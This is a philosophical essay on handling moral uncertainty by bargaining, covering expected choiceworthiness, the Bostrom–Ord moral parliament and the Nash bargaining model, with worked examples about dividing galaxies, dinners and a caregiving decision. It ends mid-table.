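# Bargaining between moral theories and compromise over the long-term future

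## Two kinds of compromise, between moral theories and between groups

Bargaining lets parties who want different things settle on an outcome that each prefers to no agreement. Philosophers have applied it to two problems about value. In the first, a person who does not know which moral theory is true might act as if representatives of the theories she finds plausible were negotiating with each other. In the second, groups with different values have to share the resources of the long-term future.

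The question of how to use the galaxies that humanity could one day reach might face one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, or a civilisation whose members hold different theories. Suppose the person is fairly confident in something like common-sense morality, on which a happy and just society in the Milky Way would be about as good as the future could get. She also gives some weight to total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so every further galaxy of happy lives adds as much as the last. In the civilisation, everyone is certain of their own moral view, but most people hold the common-sense view and a minority are total utilitarians. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could still bring about an excellent future, describes a settlement for a civilisation of this kind.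 The majority builds its utopia in the Milky Way, the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies, and each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards.

It is less obvious what the lone decision-maker should do. She has no other party to bargain with, and if she hands over nearly all the galaxies, she does so because of a theory she thinks is probably false.

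### Moral uncertainty, credence and choiceworthiness

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters morally, and how much, rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if Alice knows all of this, she may not know whether she has a duty to buy the nets, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and more research on malaria would not resolve that. A government considering a carbon tax can be in the same position. Even with a perfect forecast of the tax's effects, it could still be unsure how much the interests of future people count against those of people alive now.

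Some philosophers think the only thing to say about how Alice should act, given her doubts, is that she should do whatever the true theory requires. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case about dinner. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks that animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she is not sure. The risotto is better on one of her hypotheses and worse on neither, so ordering the foie gras seems to be a mistake of some kind even if animal welfare turns out not to matter. They call one option more "appropriate" than another, relative to a person's credences, if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer it.

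Any rule for what is appropriate uses two quantities, credence and choiceworthiness. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a moral theory, from 0 to 1. Real people seldom have credences as exact as 0.37, but MacAskill and colleagues hold that their argument does not depend on the exact values. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it are if the theory is true. Some theories only rank the options. Others also fix the relative sizes of the gaps between them, as a thermometer does for temperatures, so the step from A to B can be twice the step from B to C even though the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The arbitrary unit causes trouble only when someone compares a gap on one theory with a gap on another, because it is unclear how many units on one scale equal a unit on the other.

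### My favourite theory and expected choiceworthiness

The simplest rule is "my favourite theory", under which a person does whatever is permissible on the theory in which she has the highest credence. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, on which she should kill, and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory, on which killing is wrong even when it would have the better result. Under the rule, she should kill. Sophie then learns that what she took for one utilitarian theory is really two slightly different ones, which agree about this case, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. Her favourite theory is now the non-consequentialist one, so under the rule she should not kill, although she has learned nothing that bears on the choice. The standard objection is that the rule's verdicts depend on how finely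 one divides the theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give a starker example, in which a person has a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 0.1 in ethical egoism, the theory that one ought only to serve one's own interests. Under the rule she follows egoism, and may have to do something she is 90 per cent sure is wrong.

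The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two theories should count as one whenever the person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. This removes the arbitrariness, but MacAskill and colleagues think it makes matters worse, because nearly all theories differ somewhere. Their example is Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She is unsure exactly how much more, so she has a credence of 0.01 in each of 98 versions of the view, which differ only in a few very rare cases. Her remaining credence of 0.02 is in utilitarianism, so under the amended rule she acts as a utilitarian.

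Another weakness of the rule is that it ignores the stakes. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine someone with a credence of 0.51 in a theory on which option A is slightly better than option B, and 0.49 in a theory on which A is enormously worse. My favourite theory still selects A.

The main rival rule, and the most popular one among philosophers who write on the subject, is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC). For each option one takes its choiceworthiness on every theory, multiplies by the credence in that theory, and adds up:

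expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

Here p₁ is the credence in theory 1 and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on theory 1. The appropriate option is the one with the highest total. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give an example in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries are in another. A rescuer can block the giraffes' shaft and save all the giraffes, block the canaries' shaft and save all the canaries, or block neither, in which case six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. She has equal credence in two views. On the first, which the paper takes from the philosopher Peter Singer, each animal's life counts the same. On the second, from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, a canary's life counts a quarter as much as a giraffe's. If a giraffe's life is worth 1 on both views, the sums are as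 follows.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |

MEC therefore favours blocking neither shaft, even though that is not the best option on either view. (Kaczmarek and colleagues print 16 and 8 in the last row, which does not match the survivors they describe and would make MEC favour the canaries instead.) The result assumes that a giraffe's life is worth the same on both views. If it were worth 10 on Kagan's view, every number in his column would be ten times as large and blocking the giraffes' shaft would win by 55 to 54, although Kagan's ranking of the three options would not change.

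The argument for MEC rests largely on an analogy with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice when the facts are uncertain. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. They imagine someone who will not eat an animal that is a person, who is unsure whether chickens are persons, and who cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. They argue that it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the analogy is weaker than it looks, because a gambler's possible outcomes are all measured in dollars, while rival moral theories may have no common unit. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, had already pointed out that on many moral theories it is wrong to always maximise expected utility, so one cannot simply apply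 the formula to those theories.

Where moral theories share a common scale, even a modest credence in one of them can determine what someone should do. MacAskill and colleagues consider Singer's argument that failing to give a large part of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. On the estimate they use, saving a child's life through a good charity cost about $3,200. Most people would think it wrong to refuse to spend that much even to remove a one-in-ten risk that a child will drown, which suggests that the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times the stakes if he is wrong. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in his conclusion should then give. The intuition is less clear when the risk is one in a hundred, so a person whose credence is below 0.01 may perhaps keep the money. The standard complaint against MEC is that it needs a common scale, which may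 not exist, and that with one it permits fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence determines what to do because the stakes on that theory are enormous.

### Linear and satiable views

Stakes can become enormous because, on some views, each further unit of resources adds as much value as the last, without limit. These views are called linear, or resource-hungry. Total utilitarianism is the usual example, since twice as many galaxies can support about twice as many happy lives. Other views are satiable, meaning that a small share of the available resources can satisfy them almost fully. The common-sense hope for a good society in the Milky Way is satiable, and so are most ordinary wishes people have for themselves.

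A view is linear if value increases in proportion to resources, whatever the view values, so a linear view can be selfish. Forethought points out that a selfish person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more and more galaxies in the way that a collector wants coins. Someone else might want ever more shrines to her own image.

The difference between linear and satiable views matters little at ordinary levels of wealth. A utilitarian and someone who only wants a comfortable life both have uses for more money, better medicine and more knowledge, so they will often agree on what to do next. They start to disagree once the second person has everything they want, and the long-term future may hold far more than that. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that with very advanced technology the accessible region of the universe could sustain a very large population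 of people living happy lives, so each year of delay in settling it forgoes some of those lives. That loss is immense on a linear view that counts such lives, but close to nothing on a view that the Milky Way alone would satisfy.

The same sort of change can happen within one person. Forethought expects that technological progress and automation could make society's decision-makers millions or even billions of times richer than those of today. Someone who strongly wants comfort and only weakly wants to do good would then spend her first resources on comfort and nearly all the rest on doing good, because extra comfort loses value faster. The evidence so far gives this hope little support. On the essay's figures, the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent return would yield $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of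 that income. Forethought calls this evidence weak, and it is only a loose guide to a future of abundance, but it does suggest that some of the views that value extra resources most may be selfish.

How much two parties can gain from a deal also depends on the shape of their views. The utilitarians give up little in the Milky Way settlement because the other group is satiable. The settlement is an instance of moral trade, an exchange that makes the world better according to each participant's own, differing moral views. Two linear groups with different tastes have much less to offer each other, since a galaxy that goes to one is usually lost to the other.

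### From theories to groups

Plato defended a model of the state as the soul writ large. Newberry and Ord reverse the comparison, describing their approach to moral reasoning as the "state writ small". In their moral parliament, an imagined assembly, each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what to do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly base their model on a likeness between a person who is unsure about morality and a group whose members disagree. In both cases the parts conflict, but only the whole can act.

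Kaczmarek and colleagues connect the two kinds of compromise with a case about charity. Jane wants to give away her savings and is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that bringing people into existence is wrong. She could fund a fertility programme that leads to two more births, or a contraception programme that leads to two fewer. Suppose each theory has a representative in her deliberations who controls half of the money. Whatever the other does, each representative does best by funding the programme that suits their own theory, and the two gifts cancel out. Yet on both theories, buying bed nets against malaria would be better than achieving nothing, so the sensible course is to put all the money into bed nets. Toby Ord had already reached that conclusion for two people who hold the opposing views and can coordinate. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest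 that the same reasoning can apply to one person who is divided between them.

The correspondence between the two kinds of bargain runs as follows.

| Element of the bargain | One person, unsure which theory is true | One civilisation, with several groups |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Moral theory | Group with shared values |
| Weight | Credence | Power |
| Who negotiates | Imagined delegates | Actual negotiators |
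| What counts as a gain | Choiceworthiness | Preference |
| Disagreement point | Stipulated | Actual |

The disagreement point is the outcome, as each party values it, if they reach no agreement. For groups, this is a matter of fact, though perhaps one that is hard to predict. They might fight, divide the territory, or carry on as before. Forethought stresses that the result of any bargaining depends sensitively on what would happen without an agreement and on how much power each side has. There is no such fact for theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that their talk of theories bargaining is only metaphorical, so the modeller has to choose a disagreement point, such as the outcome of doing nothing, and judge that choice by whether the model gives sensible advice. The row for weights also covers two different things, since credence measures how likely a theory is to be true and power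 measures what a group is able to do.

### A satiable view and a linear one

Two invented views, C and L, illustrate the problem of the galaxies with numbers. View C has a weight of 0.99 and is satiable, and one thousandth of all resources is enough to satisfy it fully. View L has a weight of 0.01 and is linear, so it values every unit of resources equally. The weights are credences for the lone decision-maker, who is 99 per cent sure that C is correct, and shares of power for the civilisation, where the adherents of C hold 99 per cent. One thousandth is a round figure, and a group content with the Milky Way alone would need much less.

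Let s be the share of all resources that goes to the uses that C favours, with the remaining 1 − s going to the uses that L favours. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that resources used in L's way do nothing for C, that resources used in C's way do nothing for L, and that neither use is bad by the lights of the other view. Suppose also that the value of an outcome on C rises in a straight line until s reaches one thousandth and is flat from there on. Measured from 0 to 1, the value of a division is then:

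- on view C, 1000 × s, up to a maximum of 1
- on view L, 1 − s

| Share to C's uses (s) | Value on C | Value on L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.9995 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column has its own scale. A value of 1 on C means that C's adherents have everything they want, and a value of 1 on L means that L's adherents have everything there is. The numbers don't determine whether the step from 0 to 1 on L matters as much as the step from 0 to 1 on C, or a million times as much. They also don't determine the disagreement point. The lone decision-maker has to stipulate it, while for the civilisation it depends on what the adherents of C and of L could each do without the other's consent.

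## The moral parliament, in which delegates negotiate and vote

The lone decision-maker in the galaxies example is 99 per cent sure of view C and 1 per cent sure of view L, and she has no common unit for comparing them. The moral parliament gives her a procedure that doesn't need one. She imagines an assembly of a hundred delegates, 99 for C and one for L, and does whatever the assembly would decide. Her answer depends on how the delegates negotiate and vote.

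### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. The first published account is a short, informal blog post by Bostrom from January 2009, in which the delegates bargain for each other's support on various issues before they vote.

Bostrom's example is a person with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues. The utilitarian delegates can give up their influence on those issues in return for support on the few that matter most under their theory. The person might then give part of her income to research on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's whole future, and otherwise live completely selfishly. Under my favourite theory, she would act only selfishly.

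Ordinary majority voting would not produce this result, because the 90 egoists could pass any motion on their own and would have no reason to offer the other ten anything. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that the parliament decides by lottery, with an option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Ten votes would then give an option a 10 per cent chance, so even a large majority has reason to bargain for them. In fact the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. The person gets the compromises that a lottery would encourage without the risk of drawing an option that most delegates oppose. Bostrom presents the parliament as a metaphor that is "a bit under-determined" but that he thinks gets things roughly right.

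### A session with proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord set out the proposal more fully, and they call the lottery rule proportional chances voting. The simplest version has one delegate for each percentage point of credence, and a larger parliament can accommodate fractions of a point. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Delegates negotiate before the vote, and they can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, add new options to a motion, or agree to back a compromise. Each option's chance of winning is its share of the votes cast.

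Suppose a woman has to decide what to do with the coming year. She has a credence of 0.7 in a Family view, on which her first duty is to her relatives, and 0.3 in an Impartial view, on which she should help whoever needs it most. At first the motion has two options: looking after her sick father full time or working at a clinic abroad. Each view's delegates score the options out of 10 on their own scale, and nobody compares the two scales. The last row shows an option that comes up only during the negotiation.

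| Option | Family view (70 delegates) | Impartial view (30 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| Care for her father full time | 10 | 1 |
| Work at the clinic abroad | 1 | 10 |
| Care for him part time and work for the clinic from home | 6 | 6 |

If the delegates make no deal, 70 vote for full-time care and 30 for the clinic. As a lottery, that is worth 7.3 to the Family delegates (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1) and 3.7 to the Impartial delegates (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10). An Impartial delegate then proposes the part-time arrangement, and all 30 Impartial delegates offer to vote for it if 30 Family delegates do too. The vote would then be 60 for the part-time arrangement and 40 for full-time care. Both sides accept, because that is worth 7.6 to the Family delegates and 4.0 to the Impartial delegates.

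In a real lottery the woman would have a 60 per cent chance of the part-time arrangement. Newberry and Ord, like Bostrom, let the option with the most votes win, so she cares for her father part time. This result depends on the delegates' false belief that a lottery will decide. If the Family delegates knew that the option with the most votes wins, they would pass full-time care with their 70 votes and have no reason to make a deal. Newberry and Ord accept that delegates in a real parliament would eventually see through the deception, but imaginary delegates believe whatever the modeller stipulates.

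The literature on voting has a similar rule called Random Dictator, in which a lottery picks one voter to decide the outcome. Newberry and Ord think the name doesn't fit their proposal, because after a round of bargaining the winning ballot may be for a compromise.

The parliament also handles the problem of dividing up theories, which is a problem for the "my favourite theory" approach. The result is the same whether ninety utilitarian delegates form one party or ten parties of nine with slightly different theories, as long as they all vote the same way on the issue.

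### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord compare the rules on a smaller decision. Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her credence is divided between four views:

- Human Welfare (40 per cent), a form of utilitarianism on which only human welfare matters
- Vertebrate Welfare (30 per cent), on which the welfare of pigs and many other animals matters too, but that of clams is negligible
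- Animal Welfare (10 per cent), on which the welfare of all animals matters, including clams
- No Pork (20 per cent), on which eating pork is always wrong

On the three utilitarian views, only the dish with the best result for welfare is permissible.

| Dish | Human Welfare (40) | Vertebrate Welfare (30) | Animal Welfare (10) | No Pork (20) | Credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
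| Pork pie | yes | no | no | no | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | no | yes | no | yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | no | no | yes | yes | 30% |

Under my favourite theory, Kira follows Human Welfare and orders the pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that this is wrong. A related rule, "my favourite option", is to choose whatever is most likely to be permissible, which leads her to the linguine. The second rule avoids the problem of how to divide up theories, but neither rule takes the stakes into account. On Human Welfare, little more than Kira's pleasure in one meal is at stake. On the other views, the pie involves serious harm to an animal or the breach of an absolute prohibition. MEC requires numbers that the example doesn't supply, but Newberry and Ord think it would plausibly favour the curry, the only dish that isn't seriously objectionable on any of the views.

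In Kira's parliament the four views have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. All but the Human Welfare delegates firmly oppose the pie, only the ten Animal Welfare delegates firmly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. Because of the lottery, each group has a reason to persuade the others against the dish it most wants to avoid. Newberry and Ord conclude that the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry.

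That conclusion is doubtful if dinner is the only motion, because the Animal Welfare delegates have almost nothing to offer in a negotiation. The curry is the worst dish on Human Welfare, so that theory's 40 delegates will not vote for it unless they get something in return. A deal between Human Welfare and No Pork is more natural. The No Pork delegates are indifferent between linguine and curry, so they can promise their 20 votes to the linguine if some Human Welfare delegates switch to it from the pie. With the 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates, the linguine then has more than half the votes. The curry has a better chance if the parliament is also voting on other motions, because the Animal Welfare delegates can then offer votes on matters less important to them in exchange for support.

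### Split votes and real lotteries

The imaginary lottery can let an option win that most delegates strongly oppose. A commenter called Harras raised this objection in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong in which participants tried to make Bostrom's model precise. Suppose most delegates think it very important to avoid option X, but they favour different alternatives and care little which of those they get. If they believe the lottery is real, they have no reason to unite behind one alternative, because a vote for any of them reduces X's chance equally. The supporters of X may then be the largest single group. In that case X wins, because the parliament actually takes the option with the most votes, even though the person is almost sure that X is a terrible choice.

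Kira's parliament could have the same problem. If the delegates make no deals and the No Pork delegates happen to vote for the curry, the pie gets 40 votes and the other two dishes get 30 each. Kira then orders the pie, the only dish that 60 of her 100 delegates firmly oppose.

Participants in the discussion suggested several repairs. The parliament could vote on only two options at a time, or use approval voting, in which delegates can vote for as many options as they like. It could also eliminate options one at a time, with delegates who forget the earlier rounds. Each repair changes the model, and votes between two options have another problem, discussed under the next heading.

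Another solution is to actually hold the lottery. *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* gives a reason to do so, again based on the problem of dividing up theories. If a person has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, a lottery over theories gives the utilitarian option a 60 per cent chance even if she divides that credence between two versions, as long as both favour the same option. A parliament in which delegates vote on options doesn't need a lottery for this, since the utilitarian option gets 60 votes out of 100 either way. Newberry and Ord also see an obvious drawback in a real draw, which will sometimes select an option with hardly any support.

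### Cycles and who sets the motions

Votes between two options at a time can form a cycle, in which each option loses to another. Newberry and Ord give the example of a person with equal credence in three theories, which rank three options as follows.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. When the parliament faces a single motion with only two options, the delegates have nothing to negotiate over, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Newberry and Ord regard it as a major theoretical defect of the parliament, and the "my favourite option" approach shares it.

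They reply that some such defect may be unavoidable. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead about uncertainty over facts. Every way of handling that uncertainty is reckless, meaning that tiny chances of enormous gains can dominate a decision, or is excessively timid, or allows cycles of this kind. If the same holds for uncertainty about morality, avoiding fanaticism means accepting either excessive timidity or cycles. The argument makes the defect easier to excuse, but it doesn't help a person who has to choose among A, B and C.

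The order of the votes can settle the matter for her, though arbitrarily. If the parliament first votes between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. Bostrom conceded in 2009 that he and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda. On a fixed common scale, MEC avoids this problem because the order in which a person compares the options does not affect their expected choiceworthiness.

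Newberry and Ord discuss how broad a motion should be. Kira could convene her parliament for one meal, for her dinners in general, or just once, to cover every choice she will ever face. A broader motion leaves more room for compromise but makes it harder to work out what the delegates would decide. They recommend convening the parliament where doing so seems intuitively appropriate, for instance where the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly well defined. They point out that the rival rules also take the list of options as given.

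Some motions may have to be off limits, such as those that would let a coalition shut out the other theories for good. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion reported that participants in two workshops had looked for a voting system that reliably prevents this and had found none. Their example was an AI system choosing which of its values to build into its successor. Another contributor replied that the lottery device might help, because delegates who don't yet know who will be in the majority have reason to agree in advance never to pass such a motion. Delegates who expected to shut out the others might still refuse.

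### Missing rules and threats

Much of this criticism is that the proposal is unfinished. In her lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves calls Bostrom's version underspecified because it includes no bargaining or voting procedure. Newberry and Ord accept that the parliament is a family of proposals, and they show that the family can include its rivals. "My favourite theory" is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power; "my favourite option" is one with approval voting and no deals or tactics; and MEC is one in which delegates honestly score every option and the highest total wins. If so many rules fit the framework, the idea of a parliament alone gives little guidance, and Newberry and Ord admit that specifying it completely may be as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

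The choice of voting rule can decide the outcome. The *Moral Parliament Tool*, a program from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets users enter their credences in moral theories, choose among several procedures and see how the chosen one would divide a charitable budget. *Metanormative Methods*, the accompanying survey, explains that if every theory has its own favourite division of the budget, choosing the option with the most votes amounts to following the theory with the highest credence. Approval voting encourages compromise but can reward mediocrity. An option that half the delegates approve of as merely acceptable beats one that only 45 per cent approve of, even if those 45 per cent consider it by far the best.

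The moral parliament also lacks complete rules for how delegates may treat each other. In the LessWrong discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that delegates must not negotiate quite like real agents, who might threaten to adopt a terrible policy to extract concessions. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail but had not fully specified what that covers. Rethink Priorities leaves open how to prohibit extortion formally. Lying about preferences is less of a worry. The survey quotes MacAskill's point that theories are not agents, so a person who misstated a theory's ranking would only deceive herself. But a delegate can make a threat without misstating anything, so blackmail remains a problem.

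### What negotiation adds to voting

Without the negotiation stage, the woman deciding about her year would look after her father full time, by 70 votes to 30. Her delegates could not express that both views rate the part-time arrangement fairly highly. Negotiation lets the strength of a delegate's preferences affect the result without any comparison between the two views' scales. If the part-time arrangement had scored only 5 on each view, there would have been no deal, because any votes for it could be split equally between the two original options, giving a lottery worth 5.5 to each side.

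Newberry and Ord use a similar two-theory case to argue that the parliament finds compromises better than MEC does. If the woman puts both views on the same scale, the expected choiceworthiness of full-time care is 7.3, against 6 for the part-time arrangement and 3.7 for the clinic. MEC selects the compromise only if one point on the Impartial scale is worth between about 1.9 and 2.9 points on the Family scale. If the compromise scored 5 on each view, MEC would never select it, whatever the credences or the exchange rate between the scales. Newberry and Ord think that a middling option can be more appropriate than either extreme here, and that some versions of the parliament could recommend it. But delegates who judge a lottery by its average score would also reject it, for the reason just given, so the parliament's advantage over MEC is smaller than their argument suggests. The advantage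 is mainly that the parliament reaches compromises like the one that scored 6 over a wider range of credences.

The galaxies example gives a more extreme result. Without a deal, C's 99 delegates might vote to use all the resources in C's way, and L's delegate to use them all in L's way. A lottery weighted by those votes is worth 0.99 to C's delegates and 0.01 to L's. If all 100 instead vote to use one thousandth of the resources in C's way and the rest in L's, C's delegates get 1 and L's delegate gets 0.999. C's delegates remove a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing and give up nothing they value. The lone decision-maker thus gives 99.9 per cent of the galaxies to a view in which she has a credence of 0.01. This division is much like the Milky Way settlement that Forethought describes for a civilisation.

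Delegates can negotiate only if they have something to trade. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion imagined a single decision between two options, in which the slightly more probable theory has far less at stake. That theory's delegates win the vote anyway, so the stakes count for as little as they do under my favourite theory. The contributor thought this a bad outcome and pointed out that the case can't be dismissed, since someone might face one important decision on her deathbed. Another participant proposed adding dummy motions that the parliament will never carry out, so that delegates always have something to trade, and called the idea "quite ugly". Greaves finds the same limit in a bargaining version of the model, in which the relative stakes count when many issues are under negotiation but not when there are only two options.

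Like the delegates, real groups trade by giving up what they value less in return for what they value more. But a modeller can make imaginary delegates believe that a lottery gives a minority some chance of winning, whereas a real majority that can impose its will usually knows it. A real minority therefore needs another source of bargaining strength.

Even when both sides want a deal, the parliament's rules don't determine which deal they make. In the woman's case, the Impartial delegates gain if at least 25 Family delegates switch to the part-time arrangement, and the Family delegates gain if no more than 37 do. Thirty was an arbitrary choice from that range. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace debate and voting with the Nash bargaining solution, a formula that selects a particular outcome.

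## The Nash bargaining model of moral uncertainty

The woman deciding what to do with her year had delegates on both sides who could gain from a deal, but anywhere from 25 to 37 of the Family delegates might have switched their votes. Economists call this a bargaining problem. All the parties can do better with an agreement than without one, but they disagree about which agreement is best. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that selects a single agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a weighted version of it to moral uncertainty.

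### The parts of the model

The players are the moral theories in which the person has some credence. Each theory has a function that gives the choiceworthiness of every option, so u₁(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on theory 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take these numbers from how each theory ranks gambles. If, on some theory, a sure option B is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, then B lies 70 per cent of the way up from C to A on that theory's scale. Such comparisons fix the relative sizes of the gaps between options.

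The method works only for theories that rank gambles by their expected value. It excludes theories that say to always pick the gamble with the least bad worst case, and theories whose rankings form a cycle. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this awkward because a person can have some credence in such theories, but MEC has the same limitation.

The feasible set contains everything the person could do, including lotteries over her options. If she can do A or C, she can also toss a coin between them, and on each theory the coin toss is worth the average of the two. On a graph with theory 1's values along one axis and theory 2's along the other, the lotteries fill in the straight lines between the options and the space inside them. Any sensible compromise lies on the Pareto frontier, the part of the edge where any gain on one theory means a loss on another.

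The last two parts are the person's credences, p₁, p₂ and so on, and the disagreement point, which has the value d₁ on theory 1 and d₂ on theory 2. The modeller has to stipulate the disagreement point. One candidate is the worst available outcome on each theory, even if no single option is the worst on all of them. Another is a lottery that gives each theory's top-ranked option a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Delegates in the moral parliament expect roughly this lottery if they make no deal.

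### The formula

Nash's original rule treats the parties equally. It multiplies their gains over the disagreement point and selects the option with the highest product. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, option A gives each of two parties a gain of 4, and option B gives one a gain of 2 and the other a gain of 6. The gains add up to 8 either way, but the products are 16 and 12, so the rule selects A.

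A person rarely has equal credence in all her theories, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to the power of the credence:

choose the a that maximises (u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point according to every theory. With a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, the formula ranks options as Nash's original rule does. If the person in the example has a credence of 0.9 in the theory that gains 6 from option B, the product is 4 for A and about 5.4 for B (2^0.1 × 6^0.9), so B ranks higher. B ranks above A whenever that credence is more than about 0.63.

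The formula also determines how large a deal the woman's delegates should make. If the disagreement point is the lottery they expected without a deal, the formula selects a 58 per cent chance of the part-time arrangement and a 42 per cent chance of full-time care. In the parliament, that is the deal in which 28 Family delegates switch. But the woman would run this lottery, whereas the parliament takes the option with the most votes. The result also depends on the stipulated disagreement point, and if that is the worst available outcome on each view, the chance of the part-time arrangement rises to 67.5 per cent.

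### Units and copies

The formula needs no common unit between theories. Multiplying all of theory 2's numbers by ten makes every gain on theory 2 ten times as large, which multiplies every option's product by 10^p₂ and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding a constant to a theory's numbers doesn't affect the ranking either, because it shifts the options and the disagreement point equally and leaves the gains the same.

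The formula compares proportional changes in the parties' gains. In the example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, moving from A to B halves one party's gain and raises the other's by half, whatever the unit. Kaczmarek and colleagues count not needing a common unit as an important advantage over MEC. Two people can strike a bargain without first working out an exchange rate between their satisfactions.

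Dividing a theory into copies changes nothing either. Sophie, who could kill one person to save ten, found that her credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism was really 0.3 in each of two versions. If an option gives a gain of g on both versions, their factors multiply to g^0.3 × g^0.3 = g^0.6, the same factor that the single theory contributed. This works only if the credences are exponents. Under Nash's original rule, each version would count as a full party, so dividing utilitarianism would give it more influence.

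The formula breaks down if the person has any credence in a theory on which every outcome is equally good. No option is a gain on that theory, so its factor, and therefore the whole product, is always zero. Greaves notes that the model then gives almost no guidance, and she takes this as a sign that moral uncertainty differs from bargaining in a way that matters.

Leaving such a theory out, as negotiators might ignore someone with nothing at stake, would fix this but create a sudden jump. If the options differ even very slightly on a theory, it gets the full weight of its credence, because the size of its units doesn't affect the result. If they don't differ at all, it gets no weight. Someone who is half sure that a choice hardly matters would then act quite differently from someone who is half sure that it doesn't matter at all.

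### Two options and a lottery

The formula has an especially simple solution when there are two theories and two options, and the disagreement point is the worst available outcome on each theory. Say that option A is better on theory 1 and option C is better on theory 2. Because the units are arbitrary, the worse option can have the value 0 and the better one the value 1 on each theory. The person can also hold a lottery with a chance λ of A and 1 − λ of C, which gives a gain of λ on theory 1 and 1 − λ on theory 2. If her credence in theory 1 is p, the formula is:

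maximise λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p)

The product is highest where its logarithm, p log λ + (1 − p) log(1 − λ), is highest. The slope of the logarithm is p/λ − (1 − p)/(1 − λ), which is positive when λ is below p, zero when λ equals p and negative when λ is above p. The solution is therefore λ = p, so the best option on each theory has a chance equal to the credence in that theory. With a credence of 0.9 in theory 1, a 90 per cent chance of A gives a product of about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for an even chance and about 0.63 for a 99 per cent chance. Certainty of A gives a product of zero, because it brings no gain on theory 2.

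Greaves illustrates the result with someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable to abstaining, and 10 per cent sure that it is seriously wrong. Under MEC, she would probably have to abstain. On the Nash model, she eats meat with 90 per cent probability. Greaves uses the credence-weighted lottery as the disagreement point, but the answer is the same, because no option is better than that lottery on both theories. Other disagreement points can change the probabilities and even make one of the two options certain.

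This is hard to accept as moral advice. Sophie would have to kill the one person with a probability of 0.6. The stakes also make no difference, so even if eating meat were a thousand times worse on the view that it is wrong, the chance of eating it would still be 90 per cent.

### A third option that is nearly as good

The model behaves more sensibly when there is a real compromise available. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, three options have these values on two theories, and the disagreement point is zero on both:

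| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
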